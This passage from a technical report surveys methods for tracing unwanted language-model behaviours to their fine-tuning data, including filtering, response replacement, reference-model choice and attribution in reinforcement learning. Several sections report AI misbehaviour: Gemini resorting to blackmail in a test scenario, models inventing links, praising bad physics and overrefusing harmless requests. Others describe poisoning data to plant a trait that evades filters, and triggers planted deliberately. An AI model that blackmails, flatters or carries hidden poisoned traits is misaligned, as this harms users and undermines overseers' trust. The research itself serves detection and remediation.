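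The search found pairs in Dolci that taught compliance with unsafe requests, as pairs in OLMo 2's data had. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the work, explains that many of these requests used a fictional setting as an excuse. Other clusters rewarded praise for nonsensical physics theories, or links to help on sensitive topics. The trained model almost always made up these links. Scores on general sycophancy tests barely changed after DPO, so those tests would have missed the physics problem. Ai2 (2026) emphasises that this kind of tracing depended on public access to the individual responses and intermediate models.

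Bhalla and colleagues found that removing data wasn't always the best remedy. For harmful requests, the most consistent method across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters was reward shaping, which keeps the pairs but changes the reward to

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Filtering can only stop a model from learning a lesson, while a large enough correction can teach the opposite.

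More specific behaviours were harder to remove. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce four, including the invented links and the praise for bad physics, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. Another of the four was writing a peculiar genre of fan fiction. Even after they filtered out the relevant preference pairs, DPO made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model had already learned the genre there, and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones that rewarded fan fiction in general, strengthened the tendency.

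## OLMo 3 instruction training: when removing the flagged examples changes little

Supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected responses to subtract, may matter more for safety than later training stages. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) compared two Gemini models that had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining with the production versions, which had gone through further stages. Their scores on safety and alignment tests were very similar, although the paper doesn't extend this finding to other model families.

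In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tried to find the training examples responsible for seven ordinary behaviours that OLMo 3 7B shows after instruction training. Removing a small share of the data was not enough to remove six of the seven, contrary to what they had expected.

### A cheaper copy of the training stage

Between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 went through mid-training, which concentrated on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Rosser and Lee used the model at the end of mid-training as their base model. To afford many training runs, they sampled 1% of the fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples, and trained an adapter instead of the whole model. An adapter leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a product of two narrow matrices:

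$$W'=W+BA.$$

Here $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, so the adapter has rank 64. If $W$ had 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, training would adjust about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The seven behaviours were using bold type and other formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning politically liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative. Rosser and Lee wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers.

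They ranked the training examples in four ways, including EK-FAC, the gradient-based influence estimate. In another, a language model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and rated its likely effect on the behaviour. For a third, the probe, they had a larger OLMo model write responses that strongly showed the behaviour and others that strongly avoided it. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets by their activations, then scored the training examples along the classifier's direction.

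The fourth method, the activation score, is the closest to the subject of this report because it compares the base model with the fine-tuned model. Let $h(x)$ be a model's average activation over a text $x$. For $K$ questions $q_k$ that bring out the behaviour, the average shift caused by fine-tuning is

$$v=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[h^{\text{ft}}(q_k)-h^{\text{base}}(q_k)\right],$$

and the score of a training example $x$ is

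$$\frac{v^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert}\left[h^{\text{ft}}(x)-h^{\text{base}}(x)\right].$$

An example scores highly if fine-tuning moved its activation far in the same direction as it moved the activations for the questions. Xiao and Aranguri had instead compared two responses within a single model.

If fine-tuning shifts all activations in much the same way, $v$ mostly reflects that common shift, whatever behaviour the questions are about, so all seven behaviours would get nearly the same ranking. A simple precaution would be to measure the average shift on unrelated questions and subtract it from $v$.

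### What removal changed

For each behaviour and method, Rosser and Lee removed the top 10% of examples, retrained the adapter from the same starting point, and compared the result with removing 10% at random. They then repeated this with 25%. Filtering clearly affected only refusal, where the probe and the judge worked best. For the other behaviours, no method reliably beat random removal.

The probe's apparent success with ethical frameworks probably came from a training run that failed to produce a working assistant, since the retrained model scored like the base model on all the other behaviours too. A retraining test therefore needs to measure more than the target behaviour, or a failed run can look like successful filtering.

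The phrase "your feelings are valid" surprised Rosser and Lee most. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing the 2,500 top-ranked examples didn't make the model use the phrase any less, but Rosser and Lee don't report how many of the 50 were among them. They also don't report removing all of the roughly 300 examples that contain the word "feeling", which would be the simplest test.

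Two further experiments didn't depend on a ranking. In one, the researchers removed the bold markers from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text didn't fall. This measure counts an answer with one bold word the same as an answer with many, so it could have missed a drop in the amount of bold text.

In the other, they trained the adapter only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold formatting and the validation of feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal didn't increase.

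Rosser and Lee also tested refusal by adding examples instead of removing them. When they trained the model on the coding problems plus the quarter of the data that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, it began to refuse again, and it refused more than the model trained on the full sample without its top 10%. This is good evidence that the flagged examples taught refusal, since removing them had also reduced it.

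The model Rosser and Lee trained gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published version of OLMo 3 after this stage. Models that scored lower on a behaviour often gave fewer usable answers too, which makes small differences hard to interpret. The full dataset is also about 100 times larger than the sample, and training all the weights on it might teach some habits more firmly. Retraining took most of the time and money, so they could test the effect of removing more and more data for only one behaviour, presenting both sides, and one method, the judge. The judge never beat random removal in that experiment.

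### A control with known bad examples

Rosser and Lee checked their methods on a dataset where filtering should work. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
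| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation score | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |

Filtering with EK-FAC removed more bad examples than filtering with the activation score, but left about twice as much misalignment. The activation score may have found more influential examples. But Rosser and Lee give only one rate per method, so differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

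The control shows that the scoring and retraining can work, but it was much easier than the main task. The two halves of its dataset came from different sources and differed in subject, so even a search for financial terms would probably have done well. The control also removed a far larger share of the data than the main experiment did. Removing only 10%, even with perfect accuracy, would have left 4,800 bad examples among 10,800, or 44%. That is close to the 50% left by random removal, after which 13.94% of answers were still misaligned. The 10% removals in the main experiment could therefore succeed only if a behaviour depended on relatively few examples.

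### When a few words carry the lesson

The rankings may also have been poor. On Yu and colleagues' invented facts, repetition and decoys both made EK-FAC less accurate, while increasing the number of different facts had less effect. A second task taught rules for sorting objects, such as sending stalled vehicles to a particular queue. On that task, every gradient method found less than a third of the relevant documents, even without decoys.

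Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to how a standard gradient method averages over all the words in a document, when only a few of them may teach the fact. They tested two remedies with a simple method that compares gradients directly, on a dataset with 50 documents per fact and an equal number of decoys.

| How they scored each document | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|
| Standard loss, all tokens | 0.01 |
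| Standard loss, ten highest-scoring tokens | 0.30 |
| Loss without the factor $1-p$, all tokens | 0.35 |
| Loss without the factor $1-p$, ten highest-scoring tokens | 1.00 |

The gains were smaller when they removed documents and retrained on the separate benchmark of facts. With both changes, removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy by 46% instead of 30%. Most of that improvement came from changing the loss.

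BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did well throughout the artificial tests because the invented function names and rule words were distinctive. It would have fewer distinctive words to match for a habit such as a political lean. The benchmark also covers only single-token answers, so it doesn't measure how well the remedies would work on habits of style.

The probe and the activation score could have missed short phrases in Rosser and Lee's data because both average activations over the whole text. Examples contained up to 8,192 tokens each, so a four-word phrase such as "your feelings are valid" would barely affect either measure. The judge could read the phrase directly, but its instructions were to look for indirect signs, such as deference or hedging.

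Better rankings might therefore have reduced some behaviours further. But ranking quality can't explain why training on coding problems alone produced a liberal lean, or why the model kept using bold text after the bold markers were removed from the data.

### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through faint signals spread over nearly all the examples, so no small group is responsible. Or the base model may already contain one or more assistant characters with these habits, and fine-tuning may only bring them out. Almost any set of assistant responses, including answers to coding problems, could then have the same effect.

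*Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows that the first explanation is possible. In one experiment, researchers poisoned a fine-tuning dataset with a tendency to mention Catholicism. The tendency survived both paraphrasing and filtering by a language model judge that was told what to look for. The filters flagged poisoned examples about as rarely as clean ones, although the same judge caught planted traits that were more obvious. However, the researchers designed this dataset to evade filters, and ordinary fine-tuning data may not work the same way.

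Rosser and Lee lean towards the second explanation for OLMo 3. Mid-training had already exposed the model to a lot of assistant-like text. Of the 100 billion mid-training tokens, about 8 billion were reasoning traces and about 6 billion were instruction data, some of it from a collection that the fine-tuning dataset reuses. Rosser and Lee's sample contained at most 205 million tokens, because they excluded any example longer than 8,192 tokens.

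They also looked for the behaviours directly in the base model. It often strayed from the question and gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, which might look like a difference in character in a plain comparison. So they started its reasoning with "Okay,", as it often did itself, and separately counted only the usable answers. Both changes made the base model more like the fine-tuned one, and for some behaviours the gap disappeared. A clear gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that were weaker after training on coding problems alone.

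In another test, the researchers cut off responses from the published fine-tuned model just before the behaviour appeared and had both models continue them. The base model also showed most of the behaviours, except validating feelings and refusing. This test may overstate what the base model would do unprompted, because the start of a response can make the rest likely. For example, if a response has just set out one side of an argument, almost any model is likely to continue with the other side.

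When Rosser and Lee started from OLMo 3 before mid-training and trained it for four times as long, it ended up with mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better than in the earlier experiment, especially for validating feelings, and training on coding problems alone fell further short of the full result. Both changes would make sense if mid-training had helped form the assistant character. But the pretrained model gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, so they couldn't check whether it already had the behaviours.

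The two explanations may apply to different behaviours. Rosser and Lee conclude that most of the seven behaviours were already in the base model, while fine-tuning taught refusal and validating feelings. Of those two, only refusal responded clearly to filtering, so a behaviour that fine-tuning teaches isn't always easy to remove. Refusal may be easier to remove because it depends on a recognisable kind of request that coding data rarely contains. Xiao and Aranguri's success with OLMo 2 also involved refusal.

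### Replacing responses instead of deleting examples

When many examples teach the same thing, deleting a few may change little. Replacing their responses is a stronger intervention. Suppose a model learns to use bold text as often as its training answers do, and 90 out of 100 answers use it. Deleting 50 of the bold answers leaves 40 out of 50, or 80%. Replacing the same 50 with plain versions leaves 40 out of 100, or 40%.

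Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) applied this idea to two unwanted traits of Gemini: doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's instruction data. The model acquired both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not when it was trained on OLMo's original responses, which other models had written. The traits therefore depended on the responses and not on pretraining alone.

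They then replaced Gemini's responses with OLMo's for only the 734 prompts where at least one of the two responses mentioned a date. This removed the confusion about the date, but deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts where a response involved role play. Gemini's responses to either group were also enough to produce the corresponding trait when all the other responses were OLMo's.

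Google DeepMind suggests that after a deletion, the model still learns the behaviour from milder examples elsewhere in the data. Replacement avoids this by training the model to respond differently to the same kind of prompt. A developer who relied on deletion would have wrongly concluded that the date prompts didn't matter.

Rosser and Lee could use the same exchange to help separate their explanations, for example by keeping their prompts and replacing all the responses with those of a model that doesn't lean liberal. If the lean survived, the base model would be the more likely source. Stripping the bold markers was a limited version of this test. Its failure favours elicitation, although other formatting, such as headings and lists, may have remained and suggested the same style.

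*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compared deletion and replacement more systematically on four models with one to seven billion parameters. The main behaviour was abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. The researchers ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected 1,600 from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and rewrote the responses. They did the same with random examples for comparison.

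Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction, and changing more examples didn't help. Rewriting examples worked in both directions, and the effect grew with the number rewritten. After ordinary training, OLMo 2 7B abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting random examples as abstentions raised this to 50%, while rewriting influential ones raised it to 60% or 63%, depending on which end of the ranking they came from.

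The researchers repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests. The table gives the safety scores of OLMo 2 7B on HarmBench, a set of such requests. The influential examples are those that EK-FAC rated most supportive of refusal.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Influential examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the responses to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |
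| Rewrite the responses to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |

Deleting the influential examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones, but rewriting the influential examples to comply lowered it about twice as much as rewriting random ones. The ranking therefore contained useful information that deletion alone would not have shown.

Rewriting examples can't simply replace deleting them as a test of cause, because it also teaches the model something new. Rewriting the 1,600 random examples to comply lowered the score by 0.21, even though they had no special connection with refusal. Only the further drop of 0.215 reflects the choice of examples. Even that drop shows where a new response would have the most effect, which isn't necessarily where the original behaviour came from. Swapping responses between two ordinary models, as Google DeepMind did, is less artificial than inserting stock phrases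 about being ready to comply.

Rewriting influential examples as refusals can also make the model refuse harmless requests. It lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, from 0.516 to 0.252.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* also tested whether an internal direction could select examples as well as EK-FAC did. The researchers trained a probe to recognise unanswerable questions and selected the training examples that scored highest along its direction. Rewriting these to answer confidently reduced abstention about as much as rewriting the influential examples did. Rewriting them to abstain increased abstention only slightly, probably because many already contained an abstention. The influential examples scored above average along the direction but weren't the most extreme, so a method that picks the most extreme examples would have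 missed many of those where a new response had the most effect.

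## When the base model is not a valid reference group

Rosser and Lee concluded that OLMo 3's base model already had most of the behaviours they were trying to trace, so comparing it with the fine-tuned model could reveal little about where those behaviours came from. Epidemiologists face a similar problem in case-control studies, which look for exposures that were more common among people who have a disease (the cases) than among people who don't (the controls).

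*Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) gives three principles for choosing controls. The controls should come from the same population as the cases, other causes of the disease shouldn't distort the comparison, and measurements of exposure should be equally accurate in both groups.

Controls should come from the population that produced the cases, which can be difficult to identify. In a study of male infertility, a man becomes a case only if he tries to have children and seeks medical help. If the controls include men who would never seek help, anything associated with seeing a doctor may look like a cause of infertility. *Deep clinical and biological phenotyping*, the protocol for a study of newborns, explains that controls don't have to be healthy in every respect, because the population that produced the cases also includes people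 with other illnesses. By the same reasoning, a base model can have faults and still be a good reference. It should show what the fine-tuned model would be like without the training under study, and the checkpoint from just before that training usually comes closest.

Matching controls to cases on other causes of the disease reduces distortion, but if it also makes the two groups' exposures nearly the same, little is left to compare. Wacholder and colleagues call this overmatching. A developer would make the same mistake by choosing a reference model whose training data also taught the unwanted behaviour.

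Wacholder and colleagues recommend measuring cases and controls with equal accuracy because unequal errors can create an association where none exists. Equal accuracy doesn't always improve an estimate, though. In their invented example, the true odds ratio, a measure of how strongly exposure and disease are associated, is 6. The ratio falls to 3.2 if the study records the wrong exposure for a fifth of the cases, and to 2.7 if it also makes the same errors for the controls. Measuring two models with equal accuracy means using the same texts, layer and token positions, and a sparse dictionary trained on both. A dictionary trained only on the base model would probably describe the fine-tuned model less accurately, and the extra error could look like a change.

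### Two tests of a background

In the statistics of contrastive methods, a background is valid if it contains only variation that the foreground shares. Park, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Background Selection for Enhanced Contrastive Dimension Reduction*, developed a test for this called BasCoD. As Hawke and colleagues describe it in their review, each dataset varies mainly along a few directions, which form the columns of a matrix: $\Gamma_0$ for the foreground and $\Gamma_j$ for a candidate background. Let $P_0$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the foreground's directions. The background is valid if

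$$\Gamma_j=P_0\Gamma_j,$$

which means that the projection leaves its directions unchanged. BasCoD calculates the correlation between each column of $\Gamma_j$ and its projection, then combines the results into a single p-value. A small p-value suggests that the background has structure the foreground lacks. A large one doesn't prove that the background is valid, since a small sample may hide the problem.

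Hawke and colleagues had already developed a test for structure that only the foreground has, in *Contrastive dimension reduction: when and how?* (2024). Let the columns of $U_x$ and $U_y$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the leading $d_x$ directions of the foreground and the leading $d_y$ directions of the background. The singular values of $U_x^{\top}U_y$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_i$, which measure how far apart the two spaces are. The number of dimensions specific to the foreground is

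$$d_{xy}=\#\{i:\theta_i>0\}+\max(d_x-d_y,\,0).$$

Suppose there are three features, $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. The foreground varies along $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the background along $e_1$ and $e_3$. Then

$$U_x^{\top}U_y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the cosines are 1 and 0, and the angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The foreground has one dimension of its own, $e_2$. But the background is invalid, because projecting $e_3$ onto the foreground's space gives zero instead of $e_3$. The table compares this with three other backgrounds for the same foreground.

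| Background directions | Principal angles | Dimensions specific to the foreground | Valid background? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$, $e_3$ | 0°, 90° | 1 | No |
| $e_1$ | 0° | 1 | Yes |
| $e_1$, $e_2$, $e_3$ | 0°, 0° | 0 | No |
| $e_1$, $e_2$ | 0°, 0° | 0 | Yes |

The last row would be the same if $e_2$ varied ten times as much in the foreground. Both tests check which directions are present, not how much the data vary along them, so they can miss a trait that fine-tuning amplified.

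Contrastive CUR can still give correct scores when the background is invalid. In the first row, with $k=2$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, it gives $e_2$ a score of a million and $e_1$ a score of about 1. But suppose the background's variance is 100 along $e_3$ and 10 along $e_1$, while the foreground's is 10 along $e_1$ and 4 along $e_2$. With $k=1$, the method's only background vector is $e_3$, so it treats the shared feature $e_1$ as absent from the background and gives it a score of a million, while $e_2$ gets zero.

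The estimated angles are never exactly zero in real data, so the 2024 paper uses a bootstrap with 1,000 rounds. Each round resamples the foreground from the foreground samples and the background from both groups combined, so that the background contains the foreground's structure. If the largest angle in the real data exceeds the largest angle in nearly all of the rounds, the foreground probably has structure that the background lacks.

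In simulations, the average p-value was 0.81 when the foreground had no dimensions of its own and 0.03 when it had six. But the test is conservative. It gave a p-value of 0.16 for the gut infection data and 0.07 for the leukaemia data, although contrastive methods had found meaningful differences in both. Hawke and colleagues suggest that curved patterns may partly explain this, since the test assumes straight directions.

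Their review recommends checking the background, then testing for foreground-specific structure, and only then choosing a contrastive method. No one appears to have published either test on a pair of language models. With tens of thousands of texts, even trivial differences could be statistically significant, so the size of the angles would matter more than the p-value. The 2024 paper also centres each group separately, so its test would miss a shift that is the same for every text.

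### Features that fine-tuning suppressed

Suppose $e_3$ is a refusal latent that is active in the base model but not in the fine-tuned one. Vetter and colleagues found such suppressed latents in misaligned models. With the fine-tuned model as the foreground, contrastive CUR would give $e_3$ a score of zero. With the base model as the foreground, $e_3$ would rank first, so a developer should run the comparison in both directions.

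Finding the examples responsible is harder, because an example that suppresses refusal usually contains no refusal. Ranking the training data by refusal activity would put such examples at the bottom, together with every example unrelated to refusal. The projection difference can separate the two groups because it compares each training response with the base model's own response. The score along the refusal direction is strongly negative if the base model would have refused and the training response complies, and close to zero if the example is unrelated to refusal.

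Harmless fine-tuning also suppresses features. For example, a model trained on conversations may stop continuing a question with more questions. A second reference model, fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts, would help, because a feature suppressed only by training on the bad answers is more likely to be connected with the unwanted behaviour.

### Behaviours the base model already had

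If the base model could already behave in the unwanted way, comparing it with the fine-tuned model shows only what fine-tuning brought out. Kassem and colleagues check for this by steering the base model with a latent found by comparing the two models. If the base model then shows the behaviour, the latent's direction probably existed before fine-tuning. A developer should also try random directions of the same length, since strong steering can disrupt any model.

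An earlier checkpoint is a better reference for finding where a behaviour originated. If the behaviour first appears between two checkpoints, the developer can search the training data used between them. But the further back the developer goes, the more unrelated changes the comparison includes. Using a series of closely spaced checkpoints would limit the unrelated changes in each comparison.

### Differences in answer format

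A pretrained model often continues a prompt as if it were part of a web page, while a chat model answers it. Running both models on the same finished texts removes this difference in output. But the pretrained model may still process the markers between speakers very differently from the chat model, because they were rare in its training data. This variation could take up the leading background vectors, as $e_3$ did in the example with $k=1$, and make ordinary shared features look new.

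A reference model trained on matched benign data in the same format would cancel most of this difference. It would also help satisfy CFS's assumption that the variation of interest is nearly independent of the background variation. If every bad answer in the training data is also unusually short, a background with the same range of lengths can't separate badness from shortness, so both the bad and the benign answers should include short and long examples. But matching on format would be overmatching if the behaviour under study is itself a format choice, such as the use of bold text.

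### Examples the model saw most recently

Activations can also reflect when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six datasets, one after another. Each dataset contained questions and answers about different famous people, with random strings in place of their names so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. The researchers then asked a new type of question about the people and averaged the activations for each dataset. When projected onto a plane, the six averages lay roughly along a straight line, in training order.

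A linear classifier distinguished people in the first dataset from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it hadn't been trained on. Training the model on an old dataset again moved that dataset's average to the most recent end of the line. Another 30 passes through all six datasets mixed together lowered the accuracy to about 63%, still above the 50% expected by chance. Differences in the model's loss, its confidence and the size of its activations didn't fully explain the effect.

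A comparison with the base model might therefore find a direction that reflects how recently the model was trained on an example, instead of one for the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations and then on code. Ranking the examples along that direction would favour the code, even if the conversations caused the behaviour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test any attribution method, so this risk is plausible but not demonstrated.

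Shuffling the training data should largely prevent training order from affecting the comparison. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the six datasets from the start, the classifier did no better than chance. If the stages have to stay separate, the developer could train a reference model on benign versions of the same examples in the same order, so that both models carry similar traces of how recently they were trained on each example. The developer could also retrain with the stages reversed. If the ranking reverses too, it probably reflects the order.

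### Using several backgrounds

No single reference model solves all of these problems. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (Tu, Foss and Zhao, 2021) presents a contrastive method that accepts several backgrounds at once. In the paper's experiments, keeping the backgrounds separate worked better than contrastive PCA with any one of them or with all of them pooled.

Pooling backgrounds can dilute unwanted variation. If a feature has a variance of 10 in one background and 0 in another of the same size, its pooled variance is 5. A foreground variance of 8 then looks distinctive, although the feature varies more in the first background.

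For the career-advice model, the backgrounds could be the base model, an earlier checkpoint and a model trained on good career advice. Each would need its own validity check. For example, the model trained on good advice might have learned a habit of caution that the other models lack.

### Subliminal learning

All of these remedies assume that the responsible examples contain something recognisable. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, doesn't fit that assumption. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student may answer that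 it loves cats, although no training example mentions cats.

Comparing this data with general text would mainly show that it consists of numbers. A much better reference is number sequences that the same teacher wrote without the instruction, because both sets then share a subject and format and differ only slightly in which digits the teacher preferred. According to Nief and colleagues, other researchers eliminated the effect by excluding from the training loss the tokens on which the teacher and the student would have made different predictions. Comparing the two models' predictions token by token may therefore locate the signal when reading whole examples can't.

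Internal features are less useful for ranking this data. In a cat-loving student, Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder found one latent that responded to cats, scores and game levels, and another that responded mainly to digits. Nearly all the number sequences would probably activate the digit latent, so ranking by it wouldn't help the developer choose which to remove.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student when they shared a base model, but not when their base models differed. A developer could therefore test the data by fine-tuning a model from an unrelated family on it. If the unrelated model also picks up the trait, the data probably expresses it in a way that a reader or another model could recognise. If only a model with the teacher's base picks it up, searching the text for the trait is unlikely to work. The developer could then replace everything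 the teacher wrote with responses from an unrelated model.

The effect also depends on how the developer trains and tests the student. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5 7B and trained adapters of different ranks on 10,000 examples. When they used Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instructions before the user's message, the effect for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and weaker at lower and higher ranks. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared for the animals they tested.

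| System prompt during fine-tuning | System prompt during the test | Responses mentioning wolves, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 50.4% |
| Qwen's default | None | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | "You are ChatGPT..." | 95.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | Qwen's default | 0.7% |

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses. A developer who left out the system prompt when comparing the student with its base could therefore miss most of the change.

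With the default prompt, the change also depended heavily on a few tokens. For cats and eagles, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect. Leaving it on everywhere except at that word removed nearly all of the effect.

These models process each token using only the tokens before it, so the activations at the start of the system prompt are the same for every text. Any change fine-tuning makes there is a constant shift. Centring removes this shift, so contrastive CUR would miss it, but an average difference measured at those tokens would detect it.

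### Online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. These responses, called rollouts, are the training data, so the data changes as the model changes. After a thousand steps, the model may be writing responses that its original version would almost never have produced. The original version is then no longer close to the model that produces the data.

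In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution in this setting and released the software as BehaviorTrace. The planted behaviour was to answer prompts containing the invented word "frobnitz" with another invented word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B the association with ten examples, then trained it for 1,000 steps with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). During the first 200 steps, a randomly chosen half of the rollouts received a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

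In a similar earlier experiment, Nautiyal removed such rollouts and retrained the model, which lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random made no difference. But in the first run, the model trained without such rollouts still showed the behaviour about 65% of the time, because it had already learned it from the initial examples.

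GRPO writes several responses to each prompt, four in this experiment, and compares their rewards. If $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. If all four responses receive the same reward, the group teaches the model nothing. With rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0, the weights are about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, and a bonus of 1 instead of 8 would give the same weights. The bonus therefore created differences in groups that might otherwise have had none, and steps with more such groups had larger gradients.

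This was enough to make attribution look successful. Nautiyal gave each training step a single gradient and checked how many of the top-ranked rollouts had received the bonus. For the gradient methods, about 40% had, compared with 9% expected by chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. Among the early steps that had changed the model, every method was close to chance. No method could separate rollouts within a step, because they all shared one gradient.

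Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each response and compared responses within the same group. Responses in a group make very good controls for each other because they share a prompt and come from the same model at the same moment. Wacholder and colleagues describe a similar design, in which the controls for each case come from the people still at risk at the time of that case's diagnosis.

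But the responses still differed in fluency, measured by the probability the model assigned them. At the checkpoints tested, between 82% and 93% of responses contained "QZXBT", so responses without it tended to be improbable. Fluency alone predicted which responses contained the word at least as well as any gradient method. The table shows the results after Nautiyal adjusted for fluency. Each figure is the chance that a response containing the word outranked one from the same group without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

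| Training run | Ranked by gradient direction | Ranked by gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

A developer with only one of these runs could have drawn very different conclusions depending on which run it was. In the second run, Nautiyal generated new responses from the same checkpoint, and the figure for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer clearly better than chance.

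The results were more consistent for individual tokens. In all three runs, the gradient at the word "QZXBT" pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from places where the model had actually used the word, with cosine similarities from 0.11 to 0.30. A target built by placing the word at the start of a reply had a similarity near or below zero. The rest of a long response may therefore have obscured the signal. These results come from one small model and one invented word, which a text search would have found immediately. A habit such as flattery, spread over a whole response, might not produce such a clear signal.

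A second run without the bonus would be a natural benign reference for only a few updates, after which the two models would write different responses and their rollouts would no longer correspond. Checkpoints from the same run are more practical, especially those from before the behaviour becomes common. Fluency was least predictive at the checkpoint where the fewest responses contained "QZXBT", which suggests that fluency would be less of a problem earlier in training. To use this approach, the developer has to save both the checkpoints and the text of the rollouts during training. Nautiyal's logs didn't contain the text, so the analysis of individual responses had to use newly generated ones instead of the ones used in training.
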